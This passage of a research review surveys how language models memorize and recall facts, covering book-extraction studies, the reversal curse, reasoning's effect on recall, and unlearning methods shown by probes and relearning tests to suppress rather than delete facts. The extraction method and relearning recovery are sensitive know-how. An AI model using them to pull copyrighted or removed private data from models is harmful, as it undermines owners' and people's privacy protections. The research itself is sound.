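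In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with between 172 million and 432 million parameters on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They measured how often each fact appeared by counting the sentences that mentioned both of the things it connects. On facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, the models scored between 79% and 89%, and the larger ones did not consistently do better. On rarer facts, they scored between 26% and 33%, and the larger version of each design always did better.

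They fitted the following curve to the results, where *x* is the number of matching sentences and α measures how efficiently a model learns from each one:

chance of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 ÷ (1 + *x*)^α

For the best model, α was 0.12. The curve gives it a 12% chance of answering correctly with no matching sentences, 34% with 10, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. The last figure is well below the measured accuracy on common facts, so the curve fits those facts only loosely. But there is no sudden jump like those Gu and colleagues saw with uniform biographies. They had expected natural text to blur such jumps, and rough counts of matching sentences would blur them further.

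*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that more frequent facts were more likely to be recalled in every language tested, and that this link appeared early in training and strengthened over time. Frequency is a less reliable guide to whether a model retains an individual fact. *LMEnt* (2025) found that, over stretches of 20,000 training steps, models forgot about 5% of facts that appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that appeared 1 to 10 times.

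These three studies are correlational. They did not vary how often a fact appeared in training, so well-known facts may also have been stated more clearly, appeared near more related facts and involved names that were less easily confused with others. The models may also have stored some of the rare facts they got wrong but failed to recall them.

### A few books almost whole, most books barely

Average rates can hide large differences between texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that developers have used for training. At 10-character intervals through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

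That probability is the product of 50 token probabilities, so it is normally tiny. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the product was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. As a check, they ran the same test on novels published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold.

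For the two models whose results they plot in full, most books had less than 2% of their text within reach of this method. A few had nearly all of it. The figures below give the share of each book covered by passages with a probability of at least 1%, for three models whose training data included both books:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 0.4% |
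| Llama 1 65B | 25% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Cooper and colleagues could regenerate almost all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B by supplying only the book's first few words. The model had also memorized nearly all of *1984*. Its extraction rate across random passages from Books3 was about 0.6%, an average that does not reveal the near-complete memorization of these two books.

When prompted with more of the preceding text, up to 800 tokens, the model reproduced more passages, but the gains tapered off. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce much of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but not certain long stretches, at any prompt length tested. These stretches may still have affected the model's loss or taught it facts, but exact extraction cannot detect such effects.

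The gap between books probably arises because famous ones circulate in many excerpts, quotations and pirated copies. Cooper and colleagues included popular titles because they suspected this, but they did not control how many copies were in each model's training data. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues inserted passages from frequently and rarely downloaded books equally often. The 1-billion-parameter models memorized both kinds about equally, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorized the popular ones slightly more. A book's fame therefore seems to matter much less than the extra copies that come with it, at least for short passages in models of these sizes.

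Extra copies may also explain why Llama 3.1 retained more of *Harry Potter* than Llama 1 did, despite training on far more text. Dilution worked in Hubble, where the number of copies was fixed, but a larger collection of web text usually contains more copies of anything popular. The Llama models also differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot establish the cause.

### What citation counts can and cannot show

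Scientific references are a convenient test because it is easy to check them and estimate how often they appear. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 were invented. For the references to real papers, Niimi used citation counts as a proxy for frequency in the training data. References to more frequently cited papers tended to be closer to the correct ones, with a correlation of 0.75 on a logarithmic scale.

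Niimi identifies two transitions. The first is at about 90 citations, the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the data, where he says the model starts to shift from piecing references together to recalling them. The second is at 1,248 citations, above which he describes references as nearly verbatim.

The second figure is less reliable than it looks because it is the citation count of one paper in a small sample, the least-cited in the cluster of nearly perfect references. Niimi's examples of errors include papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. The sample also contains only papers the model named, so it leaves out obscure papers the model could not have named at all. Both transitions are best read as rough descriptions of this sample, not as the number of exposures a model needs to retain a fact.

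Among the partly wrong references, the accuracy of titles and first authors began to improve at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journals improved only at around 1,000 citations, probably because web pages that mention a paper often leave out these details. The biographies in Hubble were similarly uneven, although every detail in them appeared the same number of times.

Accuracy on the publication year had no relation to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a plausible year for the topic. The prompt may have contributed, since it was a request for "recent" papers and its sample format used 2023 as the year. The model gave 2023 in all four errors that he prints in detail.

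A model can also confuse similar items even when each is repeated often. One reference combined the author names from a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, with a title that resembled a survey's. Several well-cited papers on that subject have nearly the same title, and more copies of each would not necessarily prevent the confusion.

### Near-copies and complicated text

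Counts of exact copies miss much of the repetition in real corpora. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye searched The Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, for near-copies of repeated passages. Of the passages that occurred exactly 32 times, 10% also had more than 32 near-copies. According to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, they estimated that a near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. At that rate, 32 exact copies and 32 near-copies of a passage together have the effect of about 58 exact copies, so a study that counted only the exact copies would overestimate how easily the model memorizes.

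In Hubble, Wei and colleagues inserted questions from ELLie, a test of sentences with words left out, into the training data of their perturbed models. These models correctly answered over half of the questions that had not been inserted, while the standard models got almost none right. Many of the questions turned out to share their first sentence, so a question that was never inserted could closely resemble one inserted 16 times. The researchers therefore discarded ELLie as a way to study dilution.

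The complexity of a text also affects what is retained. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025) examined passages from The Pile and models with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. It estimated each passage's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how its words vary in a model's numerical representation. Part of a website's privacy policy scored about 2, and a travel description of a lakeside town in Malawi scored about 9.

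Among passages with fewer than 10 copies, models of every size were less likely to reproduce the more complex ones. With 10 to 100 copies, this effect was weaker in the large models, while the small models reproduced complex passages slightly more often than simpler ones. Above 100 copies, complexity made almost no difference. A page with an unusual life story may therefore need more copies than a page of stock phrases for a model to reproduce it.

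Arnold grouped the passages by number of copies, but did not set the number of copies or the complexity of the text. He also counted only exact duplicates. Privacy policies exist in many slightly different versions, so some of the apparent advantage of simple text could come from near-copies. That would also fit the weaker effect at high counts, where a few uncounted copies matter less.

### Rare languages, rare grammar and rare tokens

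When a language has little text on the web, a model sees anything said in it fewer times, and tokenization can make learning even harder. Badhe and colleagues explain that vocabularies optimized for English break words from other languages into many fragments. A model then has to learn a word from a long chain of pieces instead of one token. They cite weak results for Amharic and Sepedi, where scarce text and complex word forms add to the problem.

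It is hard to tell from such results whether a model lacks data or cannot learn the material. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) tested this with English grammar. It used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 types of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other contains a small error. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. A 124-million-parameter model that trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens of web text scored below 50% on nine types.

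For each of these types, the researchers trained a new model after replacing 1% of the corpus with generated documents. The documents read like ordinary writing, but about 3,000 of their sentences used the missing construction. The researchers also trained a control model on generated documents that didn't target the construction. Accuracy improved on eight of the nine types, while the control's accuracy mostly stayed close to the original model's or fell below it.

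One type of sentence pair involves "only" and "ever". "Only the clockmakers that Marrand trained have ever returned" is correct, but "The clockmakers that only Marrand trained have ever returned" is not. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 21% to 69%. The largest gain from the least data was on pairs such as "It's herself that Marrand blamed", which is correct, and "It's herself that blamed Marrand", which is not. About 30 examples in the corpus raised accuracy from 37% to 72%, and 3,000 raised it to 79%. Llama-3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 50%.

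Scarcity was therefore an obstacle, but not always the only one. After the 1% treatment, four of the eight improved types were clearly above chance, two were barely above it and two were still below. The ninth type, which did not improve at any dose, tests whether the model can tell which noun a word like "themselves" refers to when another noun is closer, as in "The clockmakers who met Marrand blamed themselves". A model that scores far below 50% consistently prefers the wrong sentence, so the new examples may have had to counteract a misleading pattern as well as supply missing information.

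Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. For the "only" sentences, for example, a dose of 0.01% gave 42% and a dose ten times larger gave 31%. The experiment is a controlled intervention, but it used one small model and one small corpus, so it does not show that 30 examples among trillions of tokens would have the same effect.

The extreme case is an under-trained token, which is in the vocabulary but almost never appears in the training data. This can happen because developers fix the vocabulary before training, sometimes using different text. The numbers that represent the token as input get a useful training signal only when it appears, so they stay close to their random starting values. Training also steadily lowers the token's probability as output, since the correct token is almost always a different one. A model of any size may be unable to repeat an under-trained token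 or make sense of a prompt that contains it.

### When one copy helps and thousands fail

A single copy of a text had a measurable effect in Hubble, but Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of its biographies after about 3,000 exposures to each. The two studies measured different things, in models of very different sizes.

Model size explains part of the contrast. Each of Gu and colleagues' biographies appeared about once per 170 million tokens at the 20% mixing ratio, which failed, and about once per 114 million at 30%, where recall began to improve. If their measured exponent holds, the threshold frequency for an 8-billion-parameter model is roughly 240 times lower, at one appearance per 27 billion tokens, or about four copies in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. This is consistent with Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model, which could complete invented biographies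 reliably after 16 copies. The close match may be partly luck, because the calculation combines different data, prompts and tests, but it shows that 16 copies can plausibly succeed in a large model where 3,000 fail in a small one.

One copy would still be too few by this calculation, so differences in the facts and the tests must explain the rest. PopQA's questions are about real people and things, and the web text may have contained the same facts in other words. If so, the inserted question only had to strengthen what the model had partly learned. HellaSwag and PIQA require the model to choose between a few answers, and all three benchmarks used questions that matched the inserted text. The people in Gu and colleagues' study appeared nowhere else, and the model had to produce the exact detail after training on varied wordings.

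The Hubble result is also an average over many questions. Each single copy appeared at a random point in training, and some appeared near the end, when models retain the most. A minority of texts that appeared late could therefore account for the whole gain, even if the models had forgotten most of the others.

The biographies may also have interfered with one another. They made up a fifth of the data and used the same few sentence patterns with different answers, while all the inserted texts in Hubble were a tiny fraction of the corpus. The longer plateau that Zucchet and colleagues saw when the data covered more people may be related. Strict scoring cannot fully explain the failure, because the jump also appeared in the loss.

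A higher score on identical questions after one copy is evidence that training left a trace, because the random draw rules out most other causes, but it is not yet evidence of a stable representation. If Hubble's corpus had contained a thousand pages like Marrand's, once each, the average score on questions copied word for word from those pages might have risen slightly. That would be little reason to expect the model to answer "Lisbon" when asked where Marrand was born.

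## Facts that are stored but hard to recall

A model that wrongly answers "Vienna" may still have the correct answer, "Lisbon", in its weights, tied to the wording of the original page. If so, training on more copies of that page may do little to help the model answer the question, but training on a page that words the fact differently might help a lot.

### Memorized biographies and unanswered questions

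Allen-Zhu and Li demonstrated this in 2023. They invented 100,000 people and wrote each one a biography with the same six kinds of detail as in their later work on capacity, always in the same order. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone, then on questions and answers about half of the people to teach the models the task. They then asked the same questions about the other half.

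With one biography per person, the models memorized the text almost perfectly. More than 99% of the time, they correctly predicted the first token of each detail. Yet they answered only 9.7% of the questions. They did best on birth dates, which came straight after the name, but even there they got only 33% right. Neither a larger model nor 1,350 exposures to each biography solved the problem. Varying the text did:

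| Biographies of each person in the training data | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes to find out what had changed inside the models. These probes are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. They applied the probes at several points in each biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe identified the employer no better than chance until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled versions of each biography, probes identified all six details almost perfectly before the model had read any of them.

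The first model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the combination of details in the sentences before it, such as the person's birth date and university. A question gives only the person's name, which isn't enough for that model to recall the employer. When the order of the sentences varies, only the name always comes before the employer, so the model learns to connect the two directly.

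If only one page mentions Marrand, her facts appear in only one wording, but pages about other people can help the model recall them. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 more people with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the people with unvaried biographies rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though the training data about them had not changed. Adding a general dataset called WikiBook did not have this effect. Mixing questions into the training data from the start also raised accuracy, to 86.6% for people with a single biography.

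These small models were trained on almost nothing but biographies. The web contains biographies in many styles, so such a complete failure is probably rare in large models. A milder version of the failure appeared in Hubble's experiment with paraphrased biographies.

### Facts that work in one direction

The "reversal curse", documented by Berglund and colleagues, has a similar explanation. A model that learns "A is B" often fails when the question starts from B. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model can recall that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but not which famous band played its first gig there. When a model trains on "The clockmaker Tovia Marrand was born in Lisbon", it predicts the city from the name but never the name from the city. The training step therefore makes "Lisbon" more probable after her name, but does not raise the probability of her name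 after "The clockmaker born in Lisbon was" by a comparable amount.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can also link details in a biography in the order they appear. In one dataset, the birth date always came before the birth city, while the order of the other details varied more. Probes identified the city much more accurately once the model had read the date.

Letting a model use the words on both sides of a gap does not necessarily solve this. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model similar to BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. It could answer questions about birth dates and majors but struggled with most other details. It could predict a hidden "Bellevue", for instance, from the state abbreviation "WA" next to it, so it had little need to connect the city with the person.

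### Separate tests for storage and recall

In a study first published in February 2026, Calderon and colleagues argue that failures of recall now cause most factual errors in the strongest models. They used an automated process to extract 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and write ten questions about each. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, collecting eight answers per question both with and without prior reasoning. Another language model graded the roughly 4.5 million answers. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

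Two of the ten questions test whether a fact is *encoded*, meaning that the model's weights contain it. In one, the model receives the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. For example, a passage on the Scottish band Love and Money, formed in Glasgow in 1985, names three musicians who had come from the band Friends Again and stops at "along with bassist". The model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson. The other test gives nearly the same text but ends with a direct question. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either test without reasoning.

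Four more questions test whether the model can give the fact without the surrounding text. Two ask for the bassist in different words, and two ask for the band that Paterson helped to form. A fact counts as *known* only if the model passes all four. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

| Model | Facts encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
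|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

In the Gemma family, larger models encoded far more facts, though the share that they encoded but failed to recall also grew. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly everything in the test, but without reasoning they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. Newer models have since appeared, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so these percentages may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

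Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones without reasoning, a gap of more than 21 points. Earlier studies had usually attributed models' errors on rare facts to limited capacity. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models have stored most rare facts, at least those on Wikipedia, but have trouble recalling them.

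### How the scoring can create a gap

The scoring rules alone could produce a gap of this kind. Passing either of two tests is much easier than passing all four. Suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of passing any question about a fact, whether or not the question comes with the original text, and that the results are independent. Then:

chance that the fact counts as encoded = 1 − (1 − *p*)²

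chance that the fact counts as known = *p*⁴

Working backward from Gemini 3 Pro's encoding rates gives *p*, and *p* then gives the share of facts that the model should know:

| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded, as measured | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Implied chance of passing each question | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Known, as calculated | 75% | 34% |
| Known among encoded facts, as measured | 84.6% | 63.3% |

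The calculated gap is about 40 points, nearly twice the measured gap, although the calculation assumes that recall is no harder than passing the encoding tests. By the same reasoning, the headline encoding rate of 98.1% implies that Gemini 3 Pro should know about 55% of all the facts, but it knew 72%.

In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the results are not independent. If they always agreed, every encoded fact would also count as known, and the scoring would create no gap. Real results fall between independence and full agreement, and a moderate amount of agreement could reproduce the measured figures without any separate problem of recall. Rare facts may have weaker traces, which are enough to pass one of two tests but not four out of four. The popularity gap by itself therefore does not show that the model stores rare facts as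 well as popular ones but cannot recall them.

Calderon and colleagues checked that their conclusions held when they raised the pass mark for each question as high as 99%. They raised it for both kinds of test, though, so a fact still had to pass only one test to count as encoded but four to count as known. Comparing a single encoding question with a single direct question would avoid this imbalance.

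A model might also pass an encoding test by guessing. The text before the answer is at least 30 words long and can narrow down a date, a place or a profession. The researchers used a language model to screen out answers that seemed easy to guess, and Gemma 3 1B's poor score suggests that a weak model can seldom guess the answer from the text. A stronger model can infer more from the same text. Encoding tests on Wikipedia pages about events that happened after a model was trained, similar to Cooper and colleagues' check with newly published novels, would show how often strong models can guess the answer.

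### Recognizing an answer without producing it

The comparison between direct and reverse questions is fairer, because each direction has two questions and the model must pass both. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. Reverse questions remained harder when Calderon and colleagues included facts that the models had not encoded, and when they compared questions with the same type of answer.

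The disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared in the multiple-choice versions. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the association in both directions but could not recall it in one of them. If so, the reversal curse is largely a failure of recall in these models.

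Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models could hardly use a fact outside its original wording. Wikipedia facts often appear elsewhere on the web in other words, so the large models' training data would have had the variety that the invented biographies lacked. The direction of the question still caused problems, even for these well-covered facts.

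Multiple-choice results need careful interpretation, though, because a model can choose correctly by ruling out the other options. For example, the published reverse question about Bobby Paterson asks which band he formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again, which the question itself rules out. A model also needs less information to recognize an answer than to produce it.

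*The Future of Facts* shows how this second difference develops during training. It taught eight open models 150 invented facts and tested whether they could produce each answer and judge a proposed one. The models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and leveled off higher.

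The same order appeared in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when the researchers asked them about stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither judge nor produce answers for the facts with the least coverage. They could judge answers for facts with more coverage, but could also produce them only for the facts with the most coverage. A model that recognizes "Lisbon" but generates "Vienna" may therefore have stored the birthplace weakly, rather than stored it strongly but failed to retrieve it.

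Models can also continue to recognize an answer after it has been corrected. After teaching the models a fact, the researchers replaced the answer throughout the training text and continued training. The models began producing the new answer but still accepted both as correct. Nothing in their training had indicated that the old answer was wrong.

### Supplying the first token

Another way to test recall is to give the model a hint. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of general-knowledge questions in English. They focused on answers of at least two tokens so that the hint was never the complete answer.

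The single-token hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. In all but the three weakest models, it corrected 40 to 50%, regardless of size. It worked best when the model had nearly started correctly on its own, fixing about two-thirds of errors when the right first token was the model's second to fifth choice and less than a third when that token ranked below the top thousand. Many of these failures resemble the "latent" passages in Pythia, where the correct token may have been only slightly less probable than a wrong one.

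A hint may also let a model guess a fact it hasn't stored. If it is told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P", it may guess "Paris". Hints did help more when the first token was longer and so revealed more, and the gains were among the smallest in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter.

To separate recall from guessing, the researchers gave four of the models a correct start and an incorrect one for the same question, such as the first token of "Paris" and the first token of "London". Both starts belonged to the same type of answer, and the model had assigned them about equal probability. The researchers used only questions for which the correct start was not among the model's likely candidates. If the starts only provided information, the model should have continued both with equal confidence. The models were more confident after the correct start in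 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

This is good evidence that the models held some information about the answers that did not show in their first choices, and it does not depend on the difference between passing one test and passing four. But the preference is modest, and greater confidence in one continuation is a weaker sign of storage than a correct answer. The models also could not use it well. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose the continuation it scored highest, it usually chose the one from its own wrong start.

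### Knowledge that a probe can read

If a model's answers understate what it has stored, its internal activations might reveal more. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared the two in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured how well different scores ranked the right answers above the wrong ones:

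knowledge = correctly ranked pairs ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

They calculated this from the model's outputs, using the probability that it would generate each answer or say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. They also calculated it from the model's internal activations, using a linear probe they had trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

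In one example, researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The published ranking has two right answers and four wrong ones, so there are eight ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put "BMW" first and ordered three of the eight pairs correctly. Ranking them by the model's judgment of each answer ordered five correctly, and ranking them by the probe's scores ordered all eight correctly.

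Across all the questions, the probe's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score from the outside. Gekhman and colleagues call this difference *hidden knowledge*. It ranged from 14% in Llama 3 8B to 57% in Gemma 2 9B. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the correct one a probability below 1%.

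This limits how much a developer can gain by sampling many answers and choosing the best. The models were right 21.2% of the time when they always picked the most probable token. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer to the samples raised it to 32.0%.

The probe compares answers to the same question, so it cannot succeed just by detecting which questions are easy. It may still respond partly to the form of an answer, since the researchers took the correct answers they added from a database, while the model generated the wrong ones. They also tested only one wording of each question and no large models. The results support the idea that these models hold usable information that does not appear in their answers, but the 40% figure may not apply to other models or kinds of fact.

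A model can also encode the limits of its knowledge without expressing them in its text. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a model with 318 million parameters on Classical Chinese. The model predicted invented historical events less well than real ones, but it used phrases such as "I do not know" more often for familiar kinds of question than for unfamiliar ones. In its training texts, such phrases were often polite formulas that came before a confident answer.

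### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This helps with mathematics, and it also helps with questions that have no steps to work through, such as where Marrand was born. In Calderon and colleagues' study, models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not know without reasoning, and at most 20% of the facts that they had not encoded.

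The models also gave correct answers more consistently when they reasoned, so they were not just trying a wider range of guesses. The Gemma models, which had no special training in reasoning, became less consistent when asked to think step by step, although they were more likely to give at least one correct answer among eight.

Reasoning helps models recall rare facts, but the results from Calderon and colleagues do not establish their claim that it helps most where recall is weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning raised recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular facts by 11.3, but the model had more rare facts left to recover. Reasoning recovered about 55% of the rare encoded facts the model had missed and 73% of the popular ones. For GPT-5, the corresponding shares were about the same for direct and reverse questions.

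Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Thinking to Recall*. They used models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, so the stored knowledge stayed the same. With up to 100 attempts per question, the models gave correct answers with reasoning on that they almost never gave with it off. For one model on one set of questions, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once.

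Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence once helped less. The benefit grew with length up to a point, about 2,000 tokens on the first set, and then declined. Filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

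The rest came largely from related facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got the right one when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the list to the model with reasoning switched off. The model then found most of the answers it had found with full reasoning, and did much better than with filler of the same length. Recalling related facts seems to give the model some of the surrounding text that a bare question leaves out, much as Calderon and colleagues' encoding tests do.

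The related facts can also be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a search engine and compared reasoning that contained only correct facts with reasoning that contained at least one error. On the harder set of questions, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time after error-free reasoning and 26.4% after reasoning with an error. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because difficult questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained when they compared answers to the same question. A model that invents a Viennese apprenticeship for Marrand may therefore be more likely to give Vienna as her birthplace.

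Models may also reason less effectively than they could when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on general-knowledge questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It found that the models do not produce their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to do better. The reasoning that works best for recall need not be logical or make sense to a human reader.

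## Facts that are stored and then suppressed by later training

A model can also answer "Vienna" even though it learned "Lisbon" and used to give that answer reliably. Its developers may have later trained it to withhold details about private people, or to stop repeating a page that its owner wanted removed. This training can change the model's answers without removing the original information from its weights.

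### How an answer becomes unlikely

The last layer of a language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Lowering one token's score by 5 divides its odds by e⁵, or about 148. A 90% probability for "Lisbon" would drop to about 6%, and another city could overtake it. Everything that led the model to connect Marrand with Lisbon can stay unchanged. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that small changes to the weights near the output can shift the log-probabilities sharply while barely changing the activations in earlier layers.

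*Do LLMs Really Forget?* proves that this separation can be complete. Suppose the information about Marrand's birthplace lies along one direction in the model's final activations, and moving along that direction adds the same amount to every token's score. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities stay the same. The birthplace is then present in the activations but has no effect on the output. The theorem shows that this can happen, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular kind of training causes it.

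When later training suppresses a fact, the model probably still stores it in many cases. Training that penalizes an answer lowers the loss as soon as the answer becomes improbable, and the loss does not reward removing the fact from the earlier layers.

### Three unlearning methods

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Retraining from scratch without that data would do this properly, but is too expensive for a large model. Developers instead adjust the finished model, using a forget set of material it should lose and a retain set of material it should keep.

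Gradient difference runs ordinary training backward on the forget set and forward on the retain set. It minimizes:

−(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set)

The number λ sets the balance between the two. Because the loss on the forget set has no upper limit, the method can always improve its objective by making the answers even less probable, and this tends to damage the model's performance on other text.

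Negative preference optimization, or NPO, adapts the preference training that developers use to build assistants. It treats each forget-set answer as a rejected response with no preferred alternative. It also compares the answer's current probability with its probability in the original model and eases off as the ratio *r* between them falls:

strength of the push = 2*r*^β ÷ (1 + *r*^β)

The push starts at 1 and fades toward zero, faster if β is large. Developers usually add a retain term here too.

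Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, trains the model to shift its activations at one chosen layer toward a random direction on forget-set text, and to keep them unchanged on other text. RMU resembles the circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering.

### Models with a known history

Researchers often look inside an unlearned model to see whether a fact is still there, but Kaleem points out that nobody had tested their tools on models where the answer was already known. His invented people made such a test possible. They included 48 whose birthplaces the models would have to forget, 60 whose birthplaces they would keep, and 48 controls he never taught to any model. Each birthplace was a single token.

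He then built three kinds of model from the same starting point:

- The taught model trained on the birthplaces until it answered essentially all the questions about them correctly.
- The never-taught model trained for the same number of passes on the same material, minus the 48 people to be forgotten. It named their birthplaces correctly 2 to 6% of the time. Kaleem trained three versions with different seeds.
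- The suppressed model started as the taught model and went through NPO with a retain term, but only its top layers could change. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, these were the last one or the last three. In Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 28, they were the last one or the last seven.

Below the trained layers, the suppressed model's activations are identical to the taught model's, bit for bit.

To compare models fairly, Kaleem stopped each one at the first checkpoint that met three conditions. The model could get at most 15% of the forgotten birthplaces right, and it had to keep at least 80% of the taught model's accuracy on the others. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could be no more than 20% above the taught model's.

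Each test gave every forgotten person a score in every model. Kaleem measured how well the scores separated two models with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person scores higher in the first model than another randomly chosen person does in the second, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation, and a value near 0 means the scores separate the models in the opposite direction.

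### Reading a fact from the inside

A linear probe predicts a city from a weighted sum of the activations at the end of a prompt such as "Tovia Marrand was born in the city of". Kaleem always tested the probe on people whose prompts he had kept out of its training, so it could succeed only if the model represented "born in Lisbon" in a similar way for different people.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final step to the activations from a middle layer, as if no layers remained. This gives a probability for each city at that depth. In the suppressed models, the probability of the correct city matched the taught model's exactly through the frozen layers and collapsed in the trained layers above them.

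For the relearning test, Kaleem briefly trained each model on the birthplaces of half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half. As a control, he trained another copy on people no model had been taught about. Knowing where one invented person was born doesn't help a model guess where another was born, so if accuracy on the untrained half rises much more than in the control, the training has probably restored access to facts already stored in the weights.

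| Test | GPT-2 Small: suppressed vs. never taught | Qwen3: suppressed vs. never taught |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, original wording | 0.55 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Answers, new wording | 0.56–0.58 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Logit lens, peak in the middle layers | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.65–0.80 |

The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart from their answers alone, but every internal test separates them to some degree. On most of the tests, differences between seeds do not explain the separation, because never-taught models with different seeds scored between 0.44 and 0.56 against each other. Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one never-taught seed, so that test has no such baseline.

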